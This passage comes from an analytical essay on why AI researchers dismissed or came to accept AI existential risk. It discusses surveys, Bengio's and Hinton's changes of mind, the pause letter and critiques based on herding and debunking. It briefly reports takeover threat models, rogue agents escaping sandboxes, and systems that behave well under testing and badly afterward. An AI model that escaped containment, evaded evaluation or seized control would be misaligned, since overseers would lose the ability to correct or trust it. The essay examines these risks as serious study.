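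In 2022, Cotra's forecast of 2040 was twenty years earlier than the field's, and the field's forecast later moved toward hers. This suggests that the concerned forecasters read the evidence better, but it doesn't explain why others read it less well.

### Objections to the surveys

The 5% in the last column of the survey table became famous, and some researchers objected to how Grace's team had obtained it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich said he was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built.

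That assumption matters for the 5% figure. Someone who gives high-level machine intelligence a 40% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of a terrible outcome if it does, sees only a 2% chance of that outcome. However, respondents also answered one of three questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports similar results for all the versions in 2023, with medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%.

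The exception supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis. The higher median came from the question that named a particular cause, people's inability to control advanced AI, but extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, and similar shares (51% and 47%) gave at least a 10% chance, but the answers are clearly rough impressions, including those from respondents who saw almost no danger.

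Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and thought this distracted people from more urgent problems. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI risk.

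Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers believe there is an existential risk, and that the subject deserves "at least one survey" without excluding other concerns. On bias, she said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that beliefs at AI Impacts were more varied than people thought.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that Grace's team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who want her to do more work, and she suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. The team found that most groups responded at similar rates and that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes, which suggests that any excess of junior people did not distort the result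 much. But these checks cannot show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones of the same rank. Such a difference could matter a great deal, because about 86% of the invited researchers did not take part.

### The 5% puzzle

Even in 2016, half the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. One would expect people who believed this to treat the problem as urgent.

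Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". According to Slate Star Codex, 39% thought the problem he described was very important or among the most important in the field, while 30% thought it was unimportant or not real. About 8% considered the problem more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 63% considered it less valuable.

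Part of the puzzle may come from comparing totals, since the 30% who saw no important problem could all have given extinction less than a 5% chance. But that cannot explain the answers about what to work on. If half the sample gave extinction at least a 5% chance and only 8% wanted to put this problem ahead of others, then at least two-fifths of the sample saw a substantial risk of disaster and still did not give it priority.

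Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) suggested, among other explanations, that researchers took their colleagues' calm as a reason not to investigate. The blogger thought this might once have been the main explanation, but that leading researchers had since expressed too much uncertainty for it to explain many of the responses. Alexander compared the respondents to people who agree that they should give most of their money to the poor but do not, because nobody else does and it would make them look weird. Giving would also cost them a lot of money, so the comparison does not isolate the fear of looking weird.

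The blogger's favorite explanation was that researchers expected the problem to become easier once people understood AI better. He guessed this accounted for 30 to 60% of the puzzle. This explanation fits the survey well, because a researcher who thinks human-level AI is 45 years away can call the problem important and still leave it for later. A belief that the problem was easy would explain less, since only 26% rated it easier than other problems in the field. Some respondents may not have taken "human extinction" literally. Others may have had no firm view and, with five outcomes to fill in, put 5% on the worst one to avoid ruling it out.

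Career risk could also matter. Suppose a researcher sees a 5% risk of extinction and a 0.01% chance that her work would prevent it, but a 50% chance of losing her job if she switched to the problem. Her work then has a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving humanity, so switching is worthwhile only if she values humanity at least 100,000 times as much as her job. She might say she does and still not act on it. This explanation does not require her to copy anyone's beliefs, but if she would lose the job because colleagues look down on the subject, herding contributes to the risk.

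Later surveys give some support to the idea that the subject's reputation mattered. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%, too large a difference to be chance. Something other than their forecasts must have changed, because neither the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence nor the median risk estimate of 5% moved much. The subject had become more respectable, but it had also acquired the technical problems that Russell said in 2014 it lacked, and either change could have led more researchers to support it.

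The next survey fits the herding explanation less well. By October 2023, famous researchers had signed public warnings about AI, so anyone who had understated the danger for fear of ridicule had less reason to do so. But the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the average estimate of that chance fell from 14% to 9%. Respondents faced no public exposure in any of the surveys, so fear may never have affected their answers much.

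Researchers can also worry about many other things more than extinction. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers, "Our survey suggests not". A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation first because she thinks it is almost certain. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

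That year, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

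## The researchers who changed their minds in 2023, and those who did not

Surveys show that in 2023 researchers began to expect human-level AI sooner, but not why any one researcher had thought it was far off. Bengio and Hinton have each explained why they had thought so. They and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. In the spring of 2023, Bengio and Hinton said publicly that they feared AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun, who had seen the same systems, disagreed.

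### What held Bengio back

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), Bengio tried to explain why he had not worried sooner. He had known the argument for AI risk for years. He had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and taken part in the 2019 exchange between Russell and LeCun. He says he understood the danger of misalignment intellectually but had not digested what it meant for his own career. He thought existential worries would matter only in a distant future, and he carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way".

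He therefore doesn't fit the claim that skeptics had never heard the argument. But he says he started reading more about AI safety only in 2023, and then concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Before that, he had understood the problem but didn't know how far anyone was from solving it.

Most of the reasons Bengio gives for his earlier view concern evidence. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current methods, which would make it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. Ng had made much the same point when he said that work on the problem was not yet productive. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, another post from 2023, Bengio considers the objection that nobody could have written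 airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, and replies, "I used to think exactly like this".

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, because it had largely mastered language. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. His papers had argued that current methods lacked some ingredient for it, but GPT-4's progress probably came mostly from more computing power and more or better data. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

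That range is too narrow, given how poor the record of AGI forecasts is. He also remembers the old estimate only approximately, since the *FAQ* gives it as 20 to 100 years. But his alarm does not depend on the exact dates. He argues that nobody can rule out AGI within a few years, and that the possible harm is large enough to justify preparing.

The *FAQ* also shows why the date mattered so much to him. It asks readers to estimate four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build affordable superhuman AI (*A*); that someone will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal (*B*); that someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (*C*); and that existing defenses would protect people anyway (*D*). The risk of catastrophe is roughly

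*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*).

Suppose a researcher puts *B* at 20%, *C* at 30% and *D* at 80%. If she puts *A* at 2%, her estimate of the risk is about 0.2%. If a new system persuades her to raise *A* to 50%, her estimate rises to 4.4%, although she has changed her mind only about timing. Someone who already accepted the rest of the argument, as Bengio seems to have done, could become alarmed by evidence about the first premise alone.

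Bengio also writes that most researchers want to believe their work does good and find it painful to think it may be very destructive, so they brush the thought aside or find "comfort in reassuring arguments". He told Time that it was like learning you had been building a bomb. Wanting to believe his work did good would have made his earlier opinion less reliable, but it is not herding. It also doesn't explain why he changed his mind, since he presumably wanted to think well of his work as much in 2023 as in 2019. It may explain why he changed his forecast after ChatGPT rather than after GPT-3.

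Bengio says very little about fear of colleagues. He describes the reassuring arguments as "commonly held in the AI community", but does not say he believed them because others did. He mentions that it is hard to accept having been wrong "in the eyes of others", and he criticizes people who ridicule opposing views as science fiction. The essay does not mention the AI winters, hostile reviewers or career risk. Bengio was one of the two most cited computer scientists in the world and had little to lose, so this omission is weak evidence about what held back doctoral students. He may also have absorbed his colleagues' opinion over decades without noticing.

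Bengio also points out that AI researchers are used to running many experiments before they draw a conclusion, and nobody can experiment on machines more capable than people. He contrasts Fermi, who thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher with Fermi's habits would say little about an unproven danger even if she felt no fear and ignored her colleagues' opinions.

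### Hinton's reasons

Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told Lazarus (2023) in *The godfather of AI* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as having thought such AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". The journalist Joshua Rothman, who interviewed him for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, remembered a figure of perhaps 100 years. On either estimate, it was understandable to think there was plenty of time.

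Hinton had also believed for "49 of the 50 years" of his career that brains were better than anything researchers could build. Google's language model PaLM shocked him because it could explain why a joke was funny. He began to suspect, for two technical reasons, that digital intelligence might be the better kind.

The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Large language models have far fewer, but Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton estimated they know a thousand times as much as a person. This suggested to him that they might learn more efficiently than brains do. They can also share what they learn, because if 10,000 copies of a network each study different data, every copy can pass its changes in connection strengths to the others. People's brains are each wired differently, so people have to teach one another slowly,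 in words.

Hinton then made the case for instrumental convergence, adding that designers will let AI systems set their own subgoals because this makes them more effective. He also argued that if several AGIs competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would replace the others. AI systems could thus begin to evolve once they competed, which challenges LeCun and Zador's claim that AI would have no drive to dominate because it had not evolved.

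Little of this reasoning was new. Researchers had been training copies of neural networks in parallel for years, and Omohundro had written about dangerous subgoals in 2008. But Hinton now thought AI was good enough for these facts to matter. He could have worked out much earlier that such systems would be hard to control if anyone built them, and he called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks". His account supports one part of the charge, that skeptics paid little attention to the argument.

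It gives much less support to the claim that they copied one another. Hinton had kept working on neural networks through the 1970s and 1980s, when most of the field had abandoned them, so he was willing to hold an unpopular opinion. He recalled that "most people thought it was way off" and then said that he had thought so too, but he did not give their opinion as his reason.

The social pressure he did mention came from his employer. He told Lazarus there was "inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation", even when the organisation doesn't tell people what to say. This may have delayed his warning, but it doesn't explain his earlier lack of concern. He also left Google because he was 75, was finding technical work harder, and wanted to praise the company's conduct without seeming biased.

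Hinton was reluctant to say how likely a catastrophe was. When Lazarus pressed him, he offered 50%, on what he called the "very sloppy" principle that people who barely understand two possibilities should treat them as equally likely.

Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other". If so, their agreement is stronger evidence than if one had persuaded the other. But they had worked on the same methods for decades and were reacting to similar systems, so they could still have made the same mistakes. By August, Bengio was citing a talk by Hinton on the advantages of digital hardware.

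### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, automate away all jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilization. Bengio signed it, and the institute's page lists 31,810 signatures. Hinton told Lazarus that he saw no chance of a pause, because China would not stop.

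One of these worries was reason enough to sign. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at MIT, emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Hardly any of them expected a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientists Moshe Vardi and Ricardo Baeza-Yates both signed, though Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

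The people who signed the letter did so mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Many were more concerned about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and weapons than about extinction. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, which would matter to anyone who wanted to slow down but not alone.

A few signers were worried about loss of control or something close to it. The programmer James Koppel thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high. Andrew Barto, Sutton's co-author, shared Russell's worry about badly specified objectives, and his concern had grown because the technology had left the laboratory. Early in his research, he said, it had been exciting when a system did something unexpected, but it "doesn't seem so cool when it's available to the world".

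The sample was small and included philosophers and business people, and Struckman and Kupiec made a special effort to reach signers at MIT. But the interviews show that the number of signatures on the letter, like the number from Puerto Rico, does not measure how many researchers feared extinction.

A statement published on May 30 is better evidence because it explicitly mentioned extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Barto, Russell, Norvig and Goodfellow signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders of Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had signed by May 30. Signers could still have thought the risk was small, or worried more about people misusing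 AI than about AI escaping control.

The statement's preamble described a problem much like pluralistic ignorance. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its claim that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* quotes its aim to "create common knowledge" of the experts who took those risks seriously. The organizers evidently thought researchers were keeping quiet, but the signatures do not show how many had been. Russell had been warning about AI risk for years, and Goodfellow had spoken at the alignment workshop in 2017. Hinton and Bengio said they had changed their minds, not that they had been hiding their fears.

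### Did skepticism collapse?

If stigma had been sustaining the skeptical view, many more researchers should have expressed concern after Hinton and Bengio spoke out. Those who had avoided the argument because it was disreputable then also had a reason to look into it.

Anonymous surveys show no such collapse. Estimates of the likelihood of an extremely bad outcome did not rise in Grace's 2023 survey, and few respondents to the University College London survey, conducted in June and July 2024, put extinction first. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Adding those who named advanced AI or human disempowerment brings the total for existential risk and alignment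 to at most 10.4%, slightly less than for malicious use alone.

These figures only rank worries, and no earlier survey included the same question, so we can't tell whether concern had grown. A member of the team wrote for Responsible AI UK that the language of existential risk seemed to have spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream. The response rate was also only 7.6%. Still, if many researchers had been privately frightened and waiting for permission to say so, we would expect extinction to rank higher a year after the statement.

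The survey also suggests that accepting the first premise of the argument for AI risk rarely leads to Bengio's level of alarm. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Only about 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. However, some of them may have expected AGI in a century, since "inevitable" sets no date.

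Other surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues summarize found a similar mixture. In a survey conducted for AAAI, 76% of the 475 members and others who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In another, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Many researchers therefore still had technical doubts about AGI, and many took risks seriously without putting extinction first.

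This is evidence against the idea that stigma alone sustained the skeptical view. Stigma may still have kept a minority quiet, since a few hundred researchers could have spoken up without noticeably changing a survey of thousands. It also doesn't rule out deference, because a student who wanted to defer to a Turing Award winner could still choose LeCun over Hinton or Bengio.

### The dispute in 2026

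The leading researchers have moved further apart as AI has improved. In November 2026 CBS News reported Bengio's latest warning in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. That month Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be unable to stop them. At the same event Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia).

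LeCun, who has left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs, remains unconvinced. The headline of an October interview sums up his position: *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he attributed recent incidents with rogue AI agents to leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. A leak explains how an agent could get out, but not why it would do so. He also called effective altruism "super toxic" and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded", but these are judgments about the people who are worried, not about their argument.

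He gave more substantial reasons in Seoul on October 12, reported in Korean by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know. He also said that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and he thinks an entirely new kind of system will be needed for that. He expects AI to improve gradually in many areas, with no superhuman machine suddenly appearing and taking over. He argued that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

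These reasons address the premises that AGI is feasible within a relevant time and that people may fail to correct it. He made similar arguments in the 2019 exchange, so he has kept his position while the technology and his colleagues' opinions have changed. The weakest point is his exception for mathematics and software. AI research consists largely of those two activities, so a system that excels at them could speed up the development of its successors. LeCun has a commercial interest in the claim that the field needs a different kind of AI, but he doubted current methods before he founded AMI Labs.

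Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, turns the herding charge against people worried about AI risk. In an October interview with Libération (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and says that letting it dominate discussion is harmful. In his view, many young employees of AI companies worry because such talk is common in their social circles. He describes them as naive, often without engineering experience, and says they gain attention and feel virtuous when they resign in protest.

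Jordan may be right about some of them. Herding can lead employees who live and work together to believe in a danger as easily as it can lead professors to dismiss one. But his explanation doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio, who had long careers in engineering and felt at ease with their work for decades. It also leaves open whether the employees have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

LeCun and Jordan have remained skeptical even though, by Cerf's account, alarm has recently become the dominant opinion. A wish to fit in with that opinion can't explain their skepticism. But both are eminent enough to disagree safely, so we can infer little from their example about what younger skeptics would say under pressure.

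### Famous colleagues or better systems?

Some researchers may have changed their minds in 2023 because Hinton and Bengio did, and others because of the same systems that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. These explanations are hard to separate because the new systems and the public warnings all came within about six months, between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The two explanations can also both be true of the same person. A researcher who had dismissed ChatGPT as a toy might have looked at it again because someone of Hinton's reputation took it seriously, then been convinced by what it could do rather than by his opinion.

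Hinton and Bengio warned that human-level AI was near and that it was dangerous. Researchers who were simply following them should have moved on both questions, but in Grace's surveys forecasts for human-level AI moved earlier while estimates of the danger did not rise. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers were responding to the systems, because GPT-4 was strong evidence that AI was advancing quickly and much weaker evidence about whether people would lose control of it. But researchers could also have followed Hinton and Bengio on timing and LeCun on danger.

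A survey in the week between the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter would have measured the effect of the new systems before most of the public warnings. But researchers would already have been reading one another's reactions to ChatGPT for more than three months.

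## The objection that explaining a belief does not refute it

Even a complete account of why machine learning researchers dismissed AI risk would leave open whether the risk is real. In a passage on Bulverism that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis complains that people now assume an opponent is wrong and then distract attention from whether he is, "the only real issue", by explaining how he became so silly. Lewis didn't object to looking for the psychological causes of an error, as long as people first showed on logical grounds that there was one.

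Lewis named the vice after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (A Pilgrim in Narnia, 2017) recounts how the young Ezekiel heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh, you say that because you are a man", and the boy concluded that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". The father's claim is a theorem of geometry and is true whatever his motives for asserting it.

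The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, cites the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, a critic would still have to find a flaw in Marx's stated reasons for them.

### Five psychological reasons

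The forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* (2023) uses invented characters to explain why people dismiss existential risks ("x-risks"). A manager at a technology company avoids thinking about the risk because AI will pay for his wife's dream house. A respected scientist learned in childhood to deny whatever made him anxious, and now denies AI risk. A young ethics researcher hears both men speak confidently at a conference and skips her own slides on existential risk for fear of looking foolish. She then tells herself that they know the field better than she does, so her case combines reputational herding with deference.

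The post grants that there are rational arguments for dismissing the risk but treats them as outside its scope, so it isn't pure Bulverism. But its characters keep giving reasons, which the post treats as symptoms. The scientist says his team spent six months testing its last model and keeps people in the loop in every critical application. The proper answer is that a capable system might behave well during tests and badly afterward, and his unhappy childhood has no bearing on whether that answer is right.

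Another character, a podcast host, asks how AI could cause a disaster and hears only general principles. The post says he lacks a vivid image of the catastrophe. One commenter suggested that he judges the danger by how easily he can recall similar events. But asking for a concrete mechanism is also a reasonable response to anyone who predicts a disaster.

Another commenter provided better evidence by describing a personal change of mind. The commenter had found the arguments for catastrophe convincing and had no coherent objection to them, but "the conclusion just sounded silly." The commenter used to reply that people in the 1800s had expected electricity to raise the dead. This isn't Bulverism, because the commenter had already judged the arguments good and the objection poor. But it is only one case, from a forum that attracts people who worry about AI.

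Skeptics have a simpler explanation, which is that people find the arguments weak. In another online discussion, a critic told a concerned writer that people were rejecting the writer's arguments for this reason, not because the writer was an outsider. The critic had examined such arguments extensively and found them weak too, and added that physicists had accepted quantum mechanics because experiments supported it.

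The critic knew one person's reasons for dismissing AI risk but was guessing about everyone else's. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard the arguments in any detail, so they can't have dismissed AI risk because they found those arguments weak. To those who had, colleagues' contempt could have made the arguments look weaker than they were. Neither the forum post nor the critic's reply shows whether the arguments are weak.

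### When the cause of a belief matters

Every belief has causes, and some of them are good reasons. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory both helps explain the belief and justifies it. Similarly, someone might tell a roboticist that she thinks AGI is far off only because her robots keep falling over. The falls may have caused her opinion, but they are also evidence for it.

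A debunking argument tries to show that a belief has the wrong kind of cause. Such arguments appear in debates about subjects as different as morality, mathematics and religion. What they have in common, according to Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, is a step from a premise about what does or doesn't explain people's mental states to a negative assessment. Kahane gives the basic structure as two premises:

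1. **Causal premise:** some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. **Epistemic premise:** that process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.

If both hold, the person's belief is unjustified. The clearest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once she learns that her belief came from a coin flip, she can't reasonably keep it on that basis.

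The causal premise requires more than showing that something influenced a belief. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on relativity. The argument works only if the off-track process rules out the belief also resting on a process that tracks the truth. Suppose a researcher avoided AGI in 1990 because the subject was disreputable, then spent thirty years finding out how badly learning programs cope with unfamiliar situations. Stigma may explain why she first doubted AGI, but she may still doubt it because of her experiments.

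Kahane calls this post hoc justification. He distinguishes it from post hoc rationalization, in which a bias also shapes the reasons a person later gives. An outsider can rarely tell which has happened and may do better to examine the reasons themselves.

The epistemic premise is also less secure than the herding charge suggests, because following colleagues can make someone more likely to be right. In the earlier cascade example, someone who joined the herd was right slightly more often than she would have been alone, so her belief was reasonable, but her agreement gave other people no new evidence. Reputational herding is a stronger case for the debunker, because a person who says whatever protects her career would say it whether or not it was true.

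Whether herding matters therefore depends on what evidence a skeptic offers. Melanie Mitchell claims that general intelligence would bring human values with it, and a critic has to answer that claim regardless of what her colleagues believe. The same is true of the other published rebuttals that gave reasons. But if someone says that AI risk can't be serious because most experts aren't worried, the experts' opinions are the evidence, and they represent fewer independent judgments if the experts formed them by following one another.

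Kahane discusses a similar distinction by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude usually neither supports nor undermines it. Parfit made an exception for the argument that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it. The explanation undermines that argument, since everyone would have the attitude even if it were not justified.

Kahane thinks this is too weak. He points out that reasons eventually run out, especially in ethics, and people then rely on intuition. If a debunking argument removes the intuition, nothing may be left to support the belief. Something similar can happen with AGI forecasts. A researcher who says "not this century" may have good evidence that current systems are limited, but the step from there to a date is partly a hunch. If she absorbed the hunch from her colleagues, she may have no other support for the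 date.

### Back to the arguments

A successful debunking argument removes a belief's support without showing that the belief is false. Kahane states that showing one belief to be unjustified doesn't justify the opposite belief. So even if herding explains why researchers dismissed AI risk, it doesn't follow that they should have been alarmed.

Suppose an outsider has read the arguments and thinks there is a 20% chance that AI risk is serious. She then learns that nearly all experts dismiss it. She believes they judged carefully and independently, so she thinks such widespread dismissal had a 10% chance if the risk was serious and an 80% chance if it was not. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to 3%.

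Later she discovers that stigma was so strong that the experts had an 80% chance of dismissing AI risk whether or not it was serious. Their dismissal is therefore not evidence either way, and her estimate returns to 20%. It should not go higher, because she has learned only about researchers, not about AI. If herding was only part of the explanation, and the experts had a 50% chance of dismissing a serious risk, her estimate should be about 14%.

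To go above 20%, she would need evidence that researchers were more likely to dismiss AI risk if it was serious than if it was not. Herding does not provide that evidence, because people who merely copy one another would not become more dismissive if the danger was real. Yampolskiy's comparison with tobacco companies suggests a possible link, since a company has more to hide when its product is deadly, but the claim that researchers concealed the risk would need separate evidence.

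### Applying the charge to both sides

Kahane says that anyone who blames an opponent's belief on an influence that does not track the truth should first rule out a similar influence on their own belief. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, suggests that people may hold their views on abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Kahane observes that Nietzsche would have seen Singer's own utilitarianism as a product of the same tradition.

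Researchers concerned about AI risk have social circles and incentives too. Many live and work together in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some people become more worried after moving there, perhaps because they hear better arguments or perhaps because they make new friends. Several organizations pay people to develop and publicize the case for AI risk, while few if any pay people to look for flaws in it. A safety researcher who concluded that the danger was small might lose her job and some of her friends, much as the skeptics Yampolskiy describes might lose their stock options.

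None of this requires dishonesty. Medieval philosophers produced many proofs of God's existence, and nobody made a comparable effort to find arguments against it. Concerned researchers can reply that most of society pushes them the other way, because the idea of machines killing everyone sounds absurd, and that some concerned researchers have published their own reasons for optimism. That is a fair reply, but a person can feel pressure from society to dismiss the risk and from her friends to exaggerate it.

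A person who discounts the opinions of only one side can reach almost any result. If opinions within each camp have a correlation of 0.3, then by the effective-number formula a thousand skeptics are equivalent to about three independent judges, and so are a hundred concerned researchers. Applying the discount only to the skeptics would turn their ten-to-one majority into a minority of about one to thirty.

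People in a camp may also agree because of who joins it. Kahane cites an example from Tim Mulgan. Philosophers widely regard Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences, as a decisive objection to the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of the unconvinced go on to become philosophers. Similar selection probably happens in AI safety, since someone who finds the argument for AI risk weak has little reason to work on it. Machine learning may attract people who feel comfortable building AI.

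In such cases each person's opinion can be sincere and carefully considered, but their agreement is still weaker evidence than it seems. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, compares this to a trial. A juror who knows a lawyer chose experts to support her side may discount their testimony, even with no reason to think the experts themselves are biased.

Ballantyne also examines how people justify calling an opponent biased. The worst way is to start out convinced that one is right and infer that anyone who disagrees must be biased. The commenter who said that Etzioni's skepticism "must be motivated cognition" came close to this. A better way is to rely on evidence so strong that it compels agreement. This works against members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the earth from space. The argument for AI risk isn't that strong, since Carlsmith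 and Thorstad both studied it closely and came to different conclusions.

The herding charge is more like an example Ballantyne takes from the philosopher David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, the man next to you says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that your own is correct. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional judge specially trained to avoid favoritism, you can no longer assume that he is biased.

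A machine learning researcher's career and colleagues may bias her toward dismissing AI risk, as fatherhood biases Aksel's father. Her experience with AI systems may partly offset this, because it gives her evidence that doesn't depend on what her colleagues think. Ballantyne doubts that people usually look for such offsetting factors in those who disagree with them. Assessing the skeptics' judgment requires asking what they know as well as listing the pressures on them.

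People also tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the "bias blind spot". According to the research Ballantyne reviews, people look for their own bias by introspection, which seldom detects it, but judge others by their behavior. A researcher worried about AI risk may remember struggling with the argument for months, but see a skeptic only shrug at it at a conference. The skeptic may remember years of failed experiments, but notice mainly that the worried researchers all seem to know one another.

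Disagreement itself can lead people to think the other side is biased. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw him as more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with it did.

Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small aircraft at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning while she feels clear-headed, so rechecking her fuel calculations doesn't help, and she needs an oxygen detector. Arguing against one's own opinion may not help either, because people who try it often become more convinced that they were right. For beliefs about AI, the closest thing to a detector is probably a record of forecasts that someone else has scored.

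Ballantyne concludes that people should hold some of their controversial beliefs with less confidence. This applies to both camps, but not necessarily to the same degree. One may have herded more than the other, and finding out requires the same kind of evidence about each.

### Different standards of evidence

The two camps could also disagree even if nobody copied anyone else's view. Suppose two researchers have read the same papers and agree that the argument for AI risk implies a 30% chance of catastrophe if it is sound and no chance if it is unsound. One thinks that untested arguments of this kind are sound half the time, so she puts the risk at 15%, while the other thinks they are sound one time in fifty, so he puts it at 0.6%. They disagree only about how far to trust abstract reasoning without data.

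This could explain why some skeptics seem uninterested in the details of the argument. A person who gives little weight to a whole class of arguments has little reason to study each one. It could also help explain why researchers' survey answers about extinction did not match their priorities, since some may not normally think about such questions in terms of probabilities.

The camps also differ about what it means to be cautious. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge. Its owners should base their revenue forecast on half the expected traffic, but its engineers should design it to carry ten times that. A skeptic and a concerned researcher might agree that nobody has shown AGI to be near or dangerous. The skeptic, thinking like a forecaster, would wait for evidence of danger, while the concerned researcher would want evidence of safety before anyone built AGI.

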